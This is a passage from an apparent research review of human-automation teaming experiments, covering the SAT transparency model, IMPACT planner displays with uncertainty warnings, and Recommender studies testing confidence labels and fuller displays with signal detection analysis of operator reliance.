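The researchers designed the displays around the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The model divides the information an operator needs about an automated system into three levels similar to these.

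Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. For the planner, this could be a map showing a boat's route to the search area. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it, for example that the boat is the fastest vehicle available and that aircraft cannot enter a no-fly zone. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about these. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might manage with only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

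Uncertainty therefore enters the model at level 3, but that level covers several kinds of information that an operator would use differently. Chen and colleagues say a level 3 display can include probabilities of success, the likelihood of error and the history of past performance. The first two are close to a confidence statement, and the third describes overall reliability. The IMPACT experiments used input warnings instead, so a benefit from "level 3 information" in those experiments is not evidence that a confidence statement would help.

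Chen and colleagues also reviewed research on how to display uncertainty. They found no agreement on the best method, but suggested showing ranges instead of single probabilities, using graphics where possible and training users to interpret extreme values. One reason for caution about numbers is that the same change can look small or large depending on the scale. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 seems slight, but looks fivefold when expressed as a rise in odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

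### What appeared on the screen

In the first IMPACT experiment, the planner's reasoning appeared in a text box and a round chart, which had a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. Bhaskara reports that the display marked uncertainty with a see-through wedge, a see-through vehicle icon and a bulleted sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The wedge and the icon could show the operator which factor and which vehicle were uncertain. They did not give the range of possible delays, which the 2014 guidelines would have recommended, or show whether a delay could make plan B the better choice. Operators could also misread the see-through icon. Chen and colleagues describe another proposed display in which an icon's opacity represents how well a vehicle suits the mission, and an operator used to that display could take a see-through icon to mean that the vehicle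 was unsuitable.

A second experiment moved this information below the map and worded the warnings differently. Each warning first named something uncertain, as in "It is uncertain how long the search will take", and then gave the assumption the planner used, in this case that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

The added assumption is an improvement because the operator can compare it with other information. An operator who has just read that the man ran into thick woodland can see that a quick search is unlikely. The sentence about fog is less useful, because the operator can't tell from it whether the planner calculated the journey at full speed or allowed for a delay.

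### The first experiment

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave each participant 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The first display showed the basic plan, the second added the planner's reasoning, and the third added level 3 information. In each block of eight missions, the planner recommended the wrong plan three times because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intentions.

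The table uses the acceptance and rejection rates Bhaskara reports. The last three columns are calculated from those rates, so they describe the whole group rather than the average participant.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.29 | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.34 | 80% |
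| Plan, reasoning and level 3 information | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.17 | 86% |

Even with the basic display, participants made slightly more right decisions than the 62.5% they would have made by always accepting the recommendation. Adding the reasoning improved both the acceptance of right plans and the rejection of wrong ones. Adding level 3 information raised the rejection of wrong plans by a further 14 percentage points, a statistically significant increase, but did not reliably change the acceptance of right ones. In a block with three wrong recommendations, participants caught about 2.4 on average with level 3 information, compared with 2.0 without it.

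Participants became better at telling right plans from wrong ones, and d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.1. If the warnings had only made them suspicious, they would have rejected more of the right plans as well. Something in the third display must have helped them tell the plans apart, or prompted them to look at information that helped.

Bhaskara attributes the third display's benefit to the uncertainty information, the only new element mentioned in Bhaskara's description of the screen. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews the research programme, describes the display as adding projections "including uncertainty". Barnes and colleagues likewise explain that a follow-up experiment separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3. The accounts therefore differ on how much other predictive information participants saw. If the programme's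 own description is right, the third display added both uncertainty and other projections, and we cannot tell from its results which helped.

### Separating uncertainty from projections

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) developed the revised interface and ran the follow-up, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*. Fifty-three students completed three blocks of eight missions, and the planner was right in five missions per block. All three displays showed the basic plan and the reasoning behind it. The second also showed projections, and the third added the two-part uncertainty statements to those projections.

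The reasoning display showed how heavily the planner weighted time, fuel or endurance, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. It also gave short arguments for each plan, such as that an aircraft called Hawk was the fastest. The projections showed each plan's expected success on the same four factors, with a sentence about the result, such as that Hawk would probably arrive first.

Performance was highest with the uncertainty display. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in rejecting wrong plans, with the same trend in accepting right ones, and conclude that uncertainty information improved performance overall. That conclusion goes beyond the published evidence. Isolating the effect of the warnings requires comparing the uncertainty display with the display that had projections but no warnings, because any gain over reasoning alone could have come entirely from the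 projections. Bhaskara notes that the 2016 paper did not report the statistics for accepting right plans, so it is unclear whether either display with projections reliably improved on reasoning alone, or whether the two differed from each other.

Full statistics might not have settled the matter either, because the experiment was small. Each of the 53 students saw three wrong recommendations per block, which gave about 160 decisions on wrong plans for each display. If students rejected about 80% of these plans and the decisions were independent, a difference between two displays would have to reach about nine percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment would probably have missed a real benefit of four or five points, which could matter a good deal in military use.

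The students also never saw uncertainty information without projections, so the experiment did not test whether warnings would have helped operators who had only the planner's reasoning. This situation is realistic, because a system may have incomplete weather data and no reliable model for predicting the outcome.

A journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), describes a different set of displays: the basic plan, the plan with reasoning, and the plan with reasoning and uncertainties. It reports better performance and better-judged reliance in the "high-transparency conditions". That phrase covers both of the richer displays, only one of which showed uncertainty, so a benefit shared by the two more likely came from the reasoning, though showing uncertainty may also have helped.

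Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time with the richer displays, but students in the follow-up took significantly longer when they had more information, probably because there was more to read. Workload did not increase significantly in either experiment. In the checking rule, the extra reading time adds to C, the burden of a check. If the warnings appear on every mission, operators spend that time even on the five in eight missions where the planner is right.

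### Whether the warnings pointed at the errors

The planner made errors because it did not take some intelligence and instructions into account. But an input warning is about something the planner already represents, so it is unclear how a warning about fog could help an operator notice a change in the commander's priorities.

Suppose the planner recommends plan A because its vehicles will arrive first, and shows the warning about fog. The commander then sends a message saying that complete coverage of the shoreline matters more than speed. Plan B covers more of the shore, so it is now the right choice. An operator who investigates the fog because of the warning will learn more about A's arrival time, which no longer determines which plan is better. The useful information is in the reasoning display, which shows that the planner gave most weight to time.

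In another mission, the warning could lead the operator directly to the error. Suppose plan A uses an aircraft with little fuel and depends on the assumption that the search will be short. If a patrol reports that the man has gone into thick woodland, the two-part warning helps the operator connect the report with that assumption and choose the plan with more endurance, even though the planner does not have the report.

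The published examples do not establish which of these situations was typical. But the study's design shows that the mere presence of a warning was a poor guide to whether the planner was right. Participants used one type of display for a whole block of missions, and the planner was right in most of them. If every mission in the block came with a warning, operators could benefit from what the warnings described, but not from the fact that one had appeared.

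The warnings may also have helped indirectly, by prompting participants to reread the messages. This would explain why the first experiment's third display led people to reject more wrong plans without rejecting more right ones. The prompt was general, but participants could learn from the messages which plans were wrong. An experiment could test this by giving one group warnings related to the new intelligence and another group warnings about unrelated conditions. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would not depend on the subject of the warning.

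A confidence statement would have had no obvious advantage on these missions, because a planner that took no account of the messages would not become less confident when one of them made its plan wrong. (A later experiment did add confidence statements to a similar vehicle task.)

Information the students already had helped them most. They could compare the planner's priorities and assumptions with the messages, and reject a plan when the two conflicted. The 2018 review gives an example of the same process. If an operator sees that a plan satisfies three constraints, and knows from intelligence reports that one of them no longer matters, the operator can tell the system to ignore it. Without the list of constraints, the operator might never notice that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

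### Trust and usability

Participants also rated their trust in the planner on a questionnaire with separate ratings for functions such as analysing information and making decisions. Trust in the planner's analysis did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in its decisions was higher with the third display than with the basic one, but trust with the reasoning display did not differ significantly from either.

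The 2018 review reports that in the follow-up, trust rose with the richer displays for the other function, the planner's ability to analyse information. Barnes and colleagues, however, found no significant increase when uncertainty was displayed. These findings are compatible if the projections caused the rise. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which reports two experiments based on the SAT model, also found that trust grew with more information but did not grow further when the display included uncertainty.

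The increase in trust may not be a good result. The planner was wrong in three of the eight missions whichever display participants used, so the display gave them no reason to think the planner had become more accurate. Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that a transparent display should sometimes reduce trust, because it can reveal that a system is unreliable. The 2018 review interprets the increase more favourably, as a sign that people come to trust a system that shows its limits. That is possible, but higher questionnaire scores could equally mean that people were more willing to accept bad plans.

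In the first IMPACT experiment, the rise in d′ is better evidence of appropriate reliance than any of the trust scores, because it reflects what the operators did. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to influence how people use a system, not how much trust they report. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's behaviour did not reflect their ratings.

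The usability ratings also conflict. Both experiments used a standard questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with ten statements, such as that they would like to use the system frequently. Participants in the first experiment rated the reasoning display and the level 3 display about equally, and both above the basic plan. In the follow-up, the projection display had the highest ratings and the uncertainty display the lowest, although Bhaskara notes that the published results do not make clear whether the differences were significant.

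The students in the follow-up therefore seem to have performed at least as well with the display they liked least. They may have rated it low because it had more text, or because it was uncomfortable to choose a plan after reading that its assumptions were doubtful. A designer who relied on the ratings alone might remove the warnings because operators dislike them, even though an unpleasant warning may still be useful if it makes an operator hesitate over a bad plan.

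### Doubtful inputs in related displays

A related project tested uncertainty displays for a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants mainly had to understand what the robot was doing, and did not choose between plans. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw its reasoning, and the third saw its projections and uncertainty as well. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation.

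A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes, separated the two parts of level 3. Projections improved people's understanding of the robot, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. The drawing of uncertainty was more informative than IMPACT's see-through icons. One solid red block beside one faint block meant that the robot would certainly use a small amount of its resources and might use a moderate amount. Viewers could see this range, but they had no decision to use it for.

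Another convoy experiment, by Wright and colleagues, shows that a vague cue about an input can do harm. An aid recommended route changes and gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason, but this benefit disappeared when the aid also displayed the age of the report, for example one hour. The experimenters did not intend the age as a statement of uncertainty, but they noted that it seemed ambiguous. Participants could not tell from an hour-old report whether the fog had cleared, making the detour unnecessary, or had become worse.

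More specific displays have done better. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, in which graphics showed the average and spread of errors in an aircraft's speed and heading. These graphics helped people more than a single probability from the automated system, even when the system also displayed the logic behind that probability. This is close to a direct comparison between information about uncertain inputs and a confidence statement. But unlike the sentence "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", the graphics showed how large the error could be.

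Colours may be enough in some tasks. Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Rovira and colleagues of a military scheduling aid that used green, yellow and red to show how reliable the information was for factors such as travel time, exposure to threats and coverage of the target. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had this display than among people who had the aid without it. The colours were still input warnings, but they let a busy operator see which input was least reliable.

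### Machine self-confidence and its factors

Robotics researchers have proposed a way to combine an overall estimate with information about its causes. Machine self-confidence, as they call it, is a system's estimate of how well it can carry out a given task. The factorised version has separate components, such as expected outcome and solver quality. Expected outcome concerns how well the plan is likely to meet the operator's requirements. Solver quality concerns whether the planning method is good enough, and had enough time, to find a good solution.

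Suppose a planner has compared nearly every possible route, but the vehicles meet their deadline in only 600 of 1,000 simulations of plan A. The expected outcome is poor, but the solver quality is high. More computing will not help, so the operator should extend the deadline, add a vehicle or find out more about the fog. In another mission, the vehicles meet the deadline in 950 of 1,000 simulations, but the planner has examined only a small fraction of the possible plans. A good result is likely, but a better plan may exist, and the operator can give the planner more time to search for it. A single combined score could be the same for both missions, and the operator could not tell them apart from it.

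Expected outcome also differs from the confidence statements discussed so far. If plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 10%, A will probably fail but is still the right recommendation. An operator who sees the 30% and switches to B lowers the chance of success. The figure is a good reason to ask whether the mission should go ahead, or whether a third plan is possible. A display that reads "30% confident" should therefore make clear whether 30% is the chance that the mission will succeed or the chance that A is better than B.

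These two factors, like a single confidence figure, cannot reflect fog that the simulation leaves out. Other factors can cover how well the system's model fits current conditions and whether the system has interpreted its instructions correctly. In the IMPACT experiments, a low score for instructions would have directed operators to the commander's messages, but the planner could produce such a score only if it received some indication that its instructions were out of date.

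A more direct remedy is to let the operator supply the missing information. According to the 2018 review, the IMPACT interface for trained military staff lets operators change the planner's constraints and ask for more of the reasoning behind a plan. An operator who learns that coverage now matters more than speed can enter the change and get a new recommendation. This corrects the input, so the operator doesn't have to guess how much the outdated priority affects the plan.

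## The vehicle recommender experiment: confidence and transparency tested together

In the IMPACT experiments, operators could see that some of the planner's inputs were uncertain, but not how confident the planner was in its advice. Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar task in 2024, but about half of their participants saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and nobody saw an input warning. They also varied how much of the aid's reasoning appeared on the screen, to test whether showing low confidence would lead people to check that reasoning more effectively.

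### Why doubtful inputs do not give a probability

An input warning doesn't give the probability that the advice is correct. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the advice may depend on several inputs that interact. Suppose ground vehicle A should arrive 6 minutes before boat B, but fog may delay A by 0 to 4 minutes and a current may speed B up by 0 to 4 minutes. Neither effect alone can change which arrives first, but together they can shift the difference in arrival times by up to 8 minutes in B's favor. If the two effects are independent and all values are equally likely, their total exceeds 6 minutes one time in eight, so an aid that accounted for both would report 87.5% confidence that A will arrive first. Now suppose both vehicles travel by land through the same fog, which delays each by the same unknown amount. The display would again show two warnings, but A would be certain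 to arrive first.

An operator who sees two warnings therefore still has to decide how closely to examine the aid's reasoning. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a confidence statement could make that decision easier, because the operator could study the display when the stated confidence is low and move on when it is high.

The researchers based their prediction on theories of supervisory monitoring, which try to explain how people divide attention when overseeing automated systems. According to these theories, people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. If low confidence makes checking seem worthwhile, a fuller display should help most on low-confidence missions. People would reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice on those missions, because a good check confirms sound plans and exposes bad ones. The researchers also considered a less welcome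 possibility, that people would use whichever source was enough for a reasonable guess and neglect the other.

### The missions and the aid's mistakes

In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions. On each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily other people could detect it. The weights of these three capabilities varied between missions. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, a student could usually decide from one capability, but weights of 45%, 45% and 10% required comparing at least two.

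The map also showed four environmental factors, such as rain. One to three of these lay on a vehicle's path and changed one of its scores, and the students could ignore the rest. An aid called the Recommender used all of this to propose one vehicle as plan A. After each mission, students learned whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had.

The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had missed a factor on a vehicle's path, miscalculated a factor's effect, or done both with different factors. On a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, it made a similar mistake that was too small to matter. This prevented students from choosing plan B whenever they spotted an error.

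The Recommender's mistakes differ from those in the IMPACT experiments, where the planner did not account for some intelligence and instructions. The map showed everything the Recommender got wrong, so a careful student could find any of its mistakes. An input warning such as "the effect of rain on fuel use is uncertain" could have directed students to one of them.

Each student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The sparse display showed the weights the Recommender gave to the three capabilities. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each capability, with bar charts of the scores. Each bar had symbols above it for the factors the Recommender had counted and the amounts it had added or subtracted.

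Suppose vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes, vehicle 2 needs 26, and rain on vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes. If the Recommender misses the rain, the fuller display's chart shows a 20-minute bar for vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it. A student who compares the chart with the map can see that the symbol is missing and that vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes. With the sparse display, the student has to calculate both vehicles' scores without seeing what the Recommender did.

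### How the labels worked

For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, as the numbers of missions in each block of 100 show.

| Label | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 60% |
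| All missions | 75 | 25 | 75% |

The other 64 students received the same advice without labels.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, in the numbers shown in the table, separately for missions where the advice was right and missions where it was wrong. The labels were therefore related to whether the advice was right, but not to which factor the Recommender had mishandled or how closely matched the two vehicles were. A real aid would probably be least confident when the margin was small, but in this experiment a mission with an obvious winner could be labeled "somewhat confident".

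Because the confidence labels were assigned at random, wrong advice labeled "highly confident" was on average no harder to detect than wrong advice labeled "somewhat confident", so any difference in how students treated the two came from the label. Random assignment also meant that students could not predict the labels from anything on the map, so the labels gave them new information, unlike the aids' doubts in the dot and photograph experiments.

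### Overall results

One table in the original article swapped the two displays' hit rates, so the fuller display seemed to make students reject more correct advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, give the right values as 86% for the sparse display and 91% for the fuller one. These agree with the article's more detailed results, shown below. The last column is calculated from the hit and correct rejection rates.

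| Display | Labels | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 82% |
| Fuller | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 87% |
| Sparse | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83% |
| Fuller | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 87% |

The fuller display improved hit rates and d′. Students also decided about a second faster with it, reported less workload, and gave higher ratings for trust and usability. But the display did not help them reject wrong advice, even though it showed where the Recommender's calculation had gone wrong.

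One explanation is that students used the chart to save themselves some arithmetic and did not check it against the map. The chart confirmed the advice when the Recommender was right, but when the Recommender was wrong, the chart showed a neat comparison of incorrect scores, with a green border around the bar of the supposedly better vehicle. The experiment did not track where students looked, so this is a guess.

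The labels had no significant overall effect on anything the researchers measured. The only sign that they interacted with the display was in the hit rates, which the fuller display raised by six points among students without labels and by four among those with labels. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it was in the opposite direction from the prediction that labels would make the fuller display more useful.

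### Results for each label

Students did respond to the labels. The table below covers only the group that saw them, and its figures for right decisions are again calculated from the published rates.

| Display | Label | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Right decisions | Right if students had accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
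| Sparse | Highly confident | 89% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
| Fuller | Somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
| Fuller | Highly confident | 93% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

With either display, the "highly confident" label raised the hit rate by four points, but it also lowered the correct rejection rate, by twelve points with the sparse display and eight with the fuller one. Students were more willing to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, did not change significantly. Across both displays, d′ was 1.87 for "somewhat confident" missions and 1.80 for "highly confident" ones.

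The last two columns show that the students' own judgement was useful on "somewhat confident" missions, where their share of right decisions was over 20 percentage points higher than if they had accepted every recommendation. On "highly confident" missions, accepting every recommendation would have been slightly better with the sparse display and about as good with the fuller one.

Students also made correct decisions more slowly when the label was "somewhat confident", averaging 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3. The article's times for each display don't match these averages or the reported effect sizes, apparently because two entries, 11.76 and 10.80 seconds, were swapped. Switching them back reproduces both averages and matches the effect sizes. The 2025 correction doesn't change these times, so the averages are safer to use than the times for each display.

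### Why 60% and 90% call for the same answer

As in the choice between the wing and tail remedies, an operator who has only a label to go on should reject the advice only if its chance of being right is below 50%. That chance was above 50% for both labels, so a student with only the label should have accepted every recommendation, as should a student with no label.

In the icing experiment, the aid's accuracy was above the threshold when its confidence was high and below it when its confidence was low. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that its high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, but its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. The pilots who always disagreed with low-confidence advice were therefore using a good rule for that aid.

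The table compares the two kinds of label for an operator who has no other evidence. It assumes that half the cases carry each label, which was true of the Recommender but is a simplification for the icing aid.

| Operator's rule | Right decisions with labels of 90% and 60% | Right decisions with labels of 89% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75% | 57% |
| Accept high confidence, reject low | 65% | 82% |

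Rejecting low-confidence advice adds 25 percentage points with the icing aid's figures but would subtract 10 points for the vehicle operators. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other about whether confidence statements work, because only the icing aid's labels could improve decisions without any checking.

The 50% threshold assumes that both mistakes are equally serious, which was how the experiment scored accuracy. If wrongly accepting advice is R times as serious as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold becomes R/(1 + R). An operator who hasn't checked the advice should then reject it at 60% confidence if R exceeds 1.5, but accept it at 90% confidence unless R exceeds 9. The labels alone could therefore be useful in a task where wrongly sending the recommended vehicle is twice as serious as wrongly sending the alternative.

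### The most that students could gain from the labels

Students could also compare the vehicles themselves, and a label could then show them how strong their own evidence needed to be before they overruled the Recommender. Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much this could help. For an operator with sensitivity d′, the response bias that produces the most right decisions is

c = −ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′,

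where p is the chance that the advice is right and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to an operator with a d′ of 2, close to the students' values.

| What the operator knows | Chance advice is right | Best c | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability only | 75% | −0.55 | 94% | 67% | 87.3% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 60% | −0.20 | 89% | 79% | 84.6% |
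| "Highly confident" | 90% | −1.10 | 98% | 46% | 93.0% |

Since half the missions carry each label, an operator who uses the labels perfectly will be right 88.8% of the time. An operator who knows the overall reliability and uses it perfectly will be right only 1.5 percentage points less often.

The students' average c was −0.23 when the label was "somewhat confident", close to the ideal. When the label was "highly confident", their average was −0.53, about half as far from zero as it should have been. They leaned more towards accepting the more reliable advice, but not far enough. These averages are only a rough guide to what each student did.

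Students rejected 64% of wrong advice labelled "highly confident", compared with 74% of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident". This drop was not necessarily a mistake, because the ideal operator in the table would reject even less of the "highly confident" wrong advice, 46%. Rejecting more would mean losing too many right plans. The stated confidence matched the aid's accuracy in this experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues rightly note that the shift would be a problem if the stated confidence were wrong, for example because the aid lacked some information.

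The same reasoning applies to the fuller display, which the researchers warn may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. The display did make students more inclined to accept advice, with c changing from −0.25 to −0.39. But if accepting incorrect advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best c for an aid that is right 75% of the time is about −0.5 at the d′ they reached with that display. On that assumption, students were still too reluctant to accept advice on average.

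The experiment would probably have missed a gain as small as 1.5 points. Perfect use of the labels would have raised d′ over all missions from 2 to about 2.17. The difference between the groups was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.3 based on the spread of individual scores. The labels could therefore still have helped nearly as much as the fuller display, which raised d′ by 0.34. The experiment measured the display's effect more precisely because every student used both displays, while only half saw labels.

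Students could also have used the labels well by following a simpler rule, working out the "somewhat confident" missions themselves and accepting the Recommender's advice on the "highly confident" ones. In practice missions without the Recommender, they were right 82% to 84% of the time, compared with its 75%. They were more accurate than the Recommender on the first kind of mission and less accurate on the second. With this rule, they would have been right about 86% or 87% of the time, assuming that the practice missions were about as hard as the later ones. With labels and the sparse display, they were right 83% of the time.

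The rule would also have saved time. Students spent about 10 seconds on each "highly confident" mission, which added up to between eight and nine minutes in a block of 100 missions. Most of that effort did not make them more accurate than accepting the advice would have. An operator with other duties could use those minutes elsewhere, but the students had no other task.

### More time without better checking

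The labels could have helped more if low confidence had led the students to check more effectively. If extra scrutiny had raised the ideal operator's d′ from 2 to 2.5 on "somewhat confident" missions, correct decisions on those missions would have risen from 84.6% to 89.7%. That would have added about 2.5 percentage points across all missions, more than the operator could have gained by adjusting response bias alone.

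The students spent 1.7 seconds longer on these missions, but their d′ was no better than on the "highly confident" ones. (The adjustment for perfect scores slightly lowers d′ on "highly confident" missions, because each block had only five with wrong advice. A perfect student would score 3.57 on them and 4.09 on the others, so correcting for this would not reveal a hidden advantage for low confidence.)

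The extra time spent with the fuller display did not lead to better checks either. On "somewhat confident" missions, the display raised the hit rate from 85% to 89% but the correct rejection rate only from 74% to 75%. These gains were no larger than those on "highly confident" missions, contrary to the prediction.

A shortage of time is an unlikely reason, since students used less than half of the 25 seconds available. Unfamiliarity with the labels is also a weak explanation, because students received feedback after every mission. They may have spent the extra time hesitating, or looked at the display without comparing it with the map. They may also not have known where to start, because a "somewhat confident" label applied to the whole recommendation and they had to search up to three relevant factors for an omission or a wrong number. An input warning could have shortened that search, but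 only if it named the right factor.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more explicit instruction in the same kind of task. When participants' trust in the aid appeared inappropriate, they received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback neither improved their accuracy nor increased the benefit of a fuller display. So the subtlety of the "somewhat confident" label is probably not the only reason it failed to improve students' checking.

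Prompts raised d′ in the drone experiment, but participants there could simply take over the inspection. A prompt to examine a chart more carefully helps only if people then find the error.

### When people know only the overall reliability

A confidence label changes from mission to mission. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) instead examined what happens when people know only roughly how reliable the aid is overall. Each of the 193 participants completed 120 missions with a version of the Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The instructions described the less reliable version as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable". Participants never saw the exact figure, but they could learn from feedback after each mission.

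These percentages are not directly comparable with the 75% in the later experiment. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if the advice was right and all the information behind it was accurate. The advice was right in more missions than they counted as reliable, because some errors in the information were too small to change the advice. A hit was also harder to achieve, because participants had to both accept the right plan and correctly say whether the information was accurate.

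People had fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable if the display showed its final scores but not how it had calculated them. This difference largely disappeared when the display also showed the environmental factors and their effects. The extra detail allowed people to recognise good advice from an aid they had reason to doubt.

The more detailed display did not protect participants from bad advice from an aid they trusted. With that display, they correctly rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. The researchers had planned this comparison, but the overall analysis showed no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections and no interaction between reliability and display, so this evidence is weaker than the result for hits.

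The pattern resembles the effect of the labels, since people reject fewer mistakes by an aid that is usually right, even if they can see how it reached its advice. But the more detailed display in the 2023 experiment removed most of the loss of hits caused by low overall reliability, while the fuller display in the 2024 experiment did not change the four-point loss caused by a "somewhat confident" label. The 2023 experiment's stricter definition of a hit may explain the difference. Only that experiment counted whether people correctly judged the accuracy of the information, and showing each factor directly helps them do this.

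### Checking without a recommendation

If the recommendation discourages people from checking, it might be better to show them the calculations and let them choose. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the system's final scores for each capability, and a third also saw how the system calculated them.

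On each mission, students in the two groups with additional information had to say whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but small, at less than one mission in 60. It offers some support for the idea that people check more closely when they have no suggested answer.

Recommendations still led students to choose better and faster. They picked the right vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. Additional information significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. However, the improvement was not significantly greater with recommendations than without, so the experiment does not establish that the information's value depends on having a recommendation.

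Finding faulty information and choosing the right vehicle are separate skills. A student who notices that the system has missed the rain must still work out whether correcting the mistake changes which vehicle is better. An operator must do the same kind of reasoning after confirming that an input warning is justified.

### Letting people open the fuller display

Another way to encourage careful checking is to let people ask for details. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments with this arrangement, in which the Recommender was right 80% of the time. Participants asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve of the 73 people in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never used it.

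People chose the fuller display mainly for missions that looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions where they chose it at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They were not significantly more likely to choose it when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Giving people the choice did not improve accuracy over always showing either display.

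A mission's difficulty is a sensible reason to open the display, but the aid can be right on a hard mission, and it can be wrong on an easy one if it misses a factor. A confidence label could give people an estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong before they decide whether to look. Neither experiment on optional displays included such labels, and in the 2024 experiment with labels, students could not choose their display. Combining labels with an optional display would show whether low confidence makes people look for more information, since researchers could count how often they opened the display.

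The article also pools six of the research group's experiments on this task, including these two. On average, the fuller display improved hits, d′ and decision speed, lowered workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to accept advice and did not improve correct rejections, so the failure to catch more wrong advice was not limited to the experiment with confidence labels.

### The missing comparison

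The vehicle recommender experiments show how people use confidence labels and explanations but did not include input warnings. No experiment discussed so far gave one group plain input warnings and another group confidence statements for the same cases. The air traffic control study by Bass and colleagues comes closest, but its graphics also showed how large the input errors could be.

In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data a system receives from uncertainty about whether its recommendations are accurate. They describe a way to sort doubtful inputs into categories, such as incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise, and to show the contribution of each source separately or in combination. Such a display could give an operator more information than the word "uncertain". But this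 is a position paper that calls for research and does not test the display against a confidence statement.

Two other studies examine a closely related question by varying the inputs or the source of the errors. In *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*, Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues studied pilots using an aid to choose among plans. When information was missing and workload was high, pilots tended to choose the aid's top plan even though it was not the best. Poor information reduced their trust, but making the automation's workings more visible compensated for this. The higher trust was not clearly an improvement, because the information was still poor.

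*Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* describes two experiments in which people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. In one, with 208 participants, the forecasts were wrong because the weather was hard to predict. In the other, with 163, they were wrong because the algorithm miscalculated. Input warnings can alert people to unpredictable weather but not to a miscalculation. However, the experiments compared causes of error, not ways of telling people about them.

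The Recommender's missions would suit a direct comparison of input warnings and confidence labels. One group could see neither, another only the warnings, a third only the labels and a fourth both. The warnings would need careful placement. If they appeared on 20 of the 25 wrong missions and 30 of the 75 right ones, as the "somewhat confident" label did, advice with a warning would be right 60% of the time. Students could then treat the warning as a confidence label without reading which factor it named.

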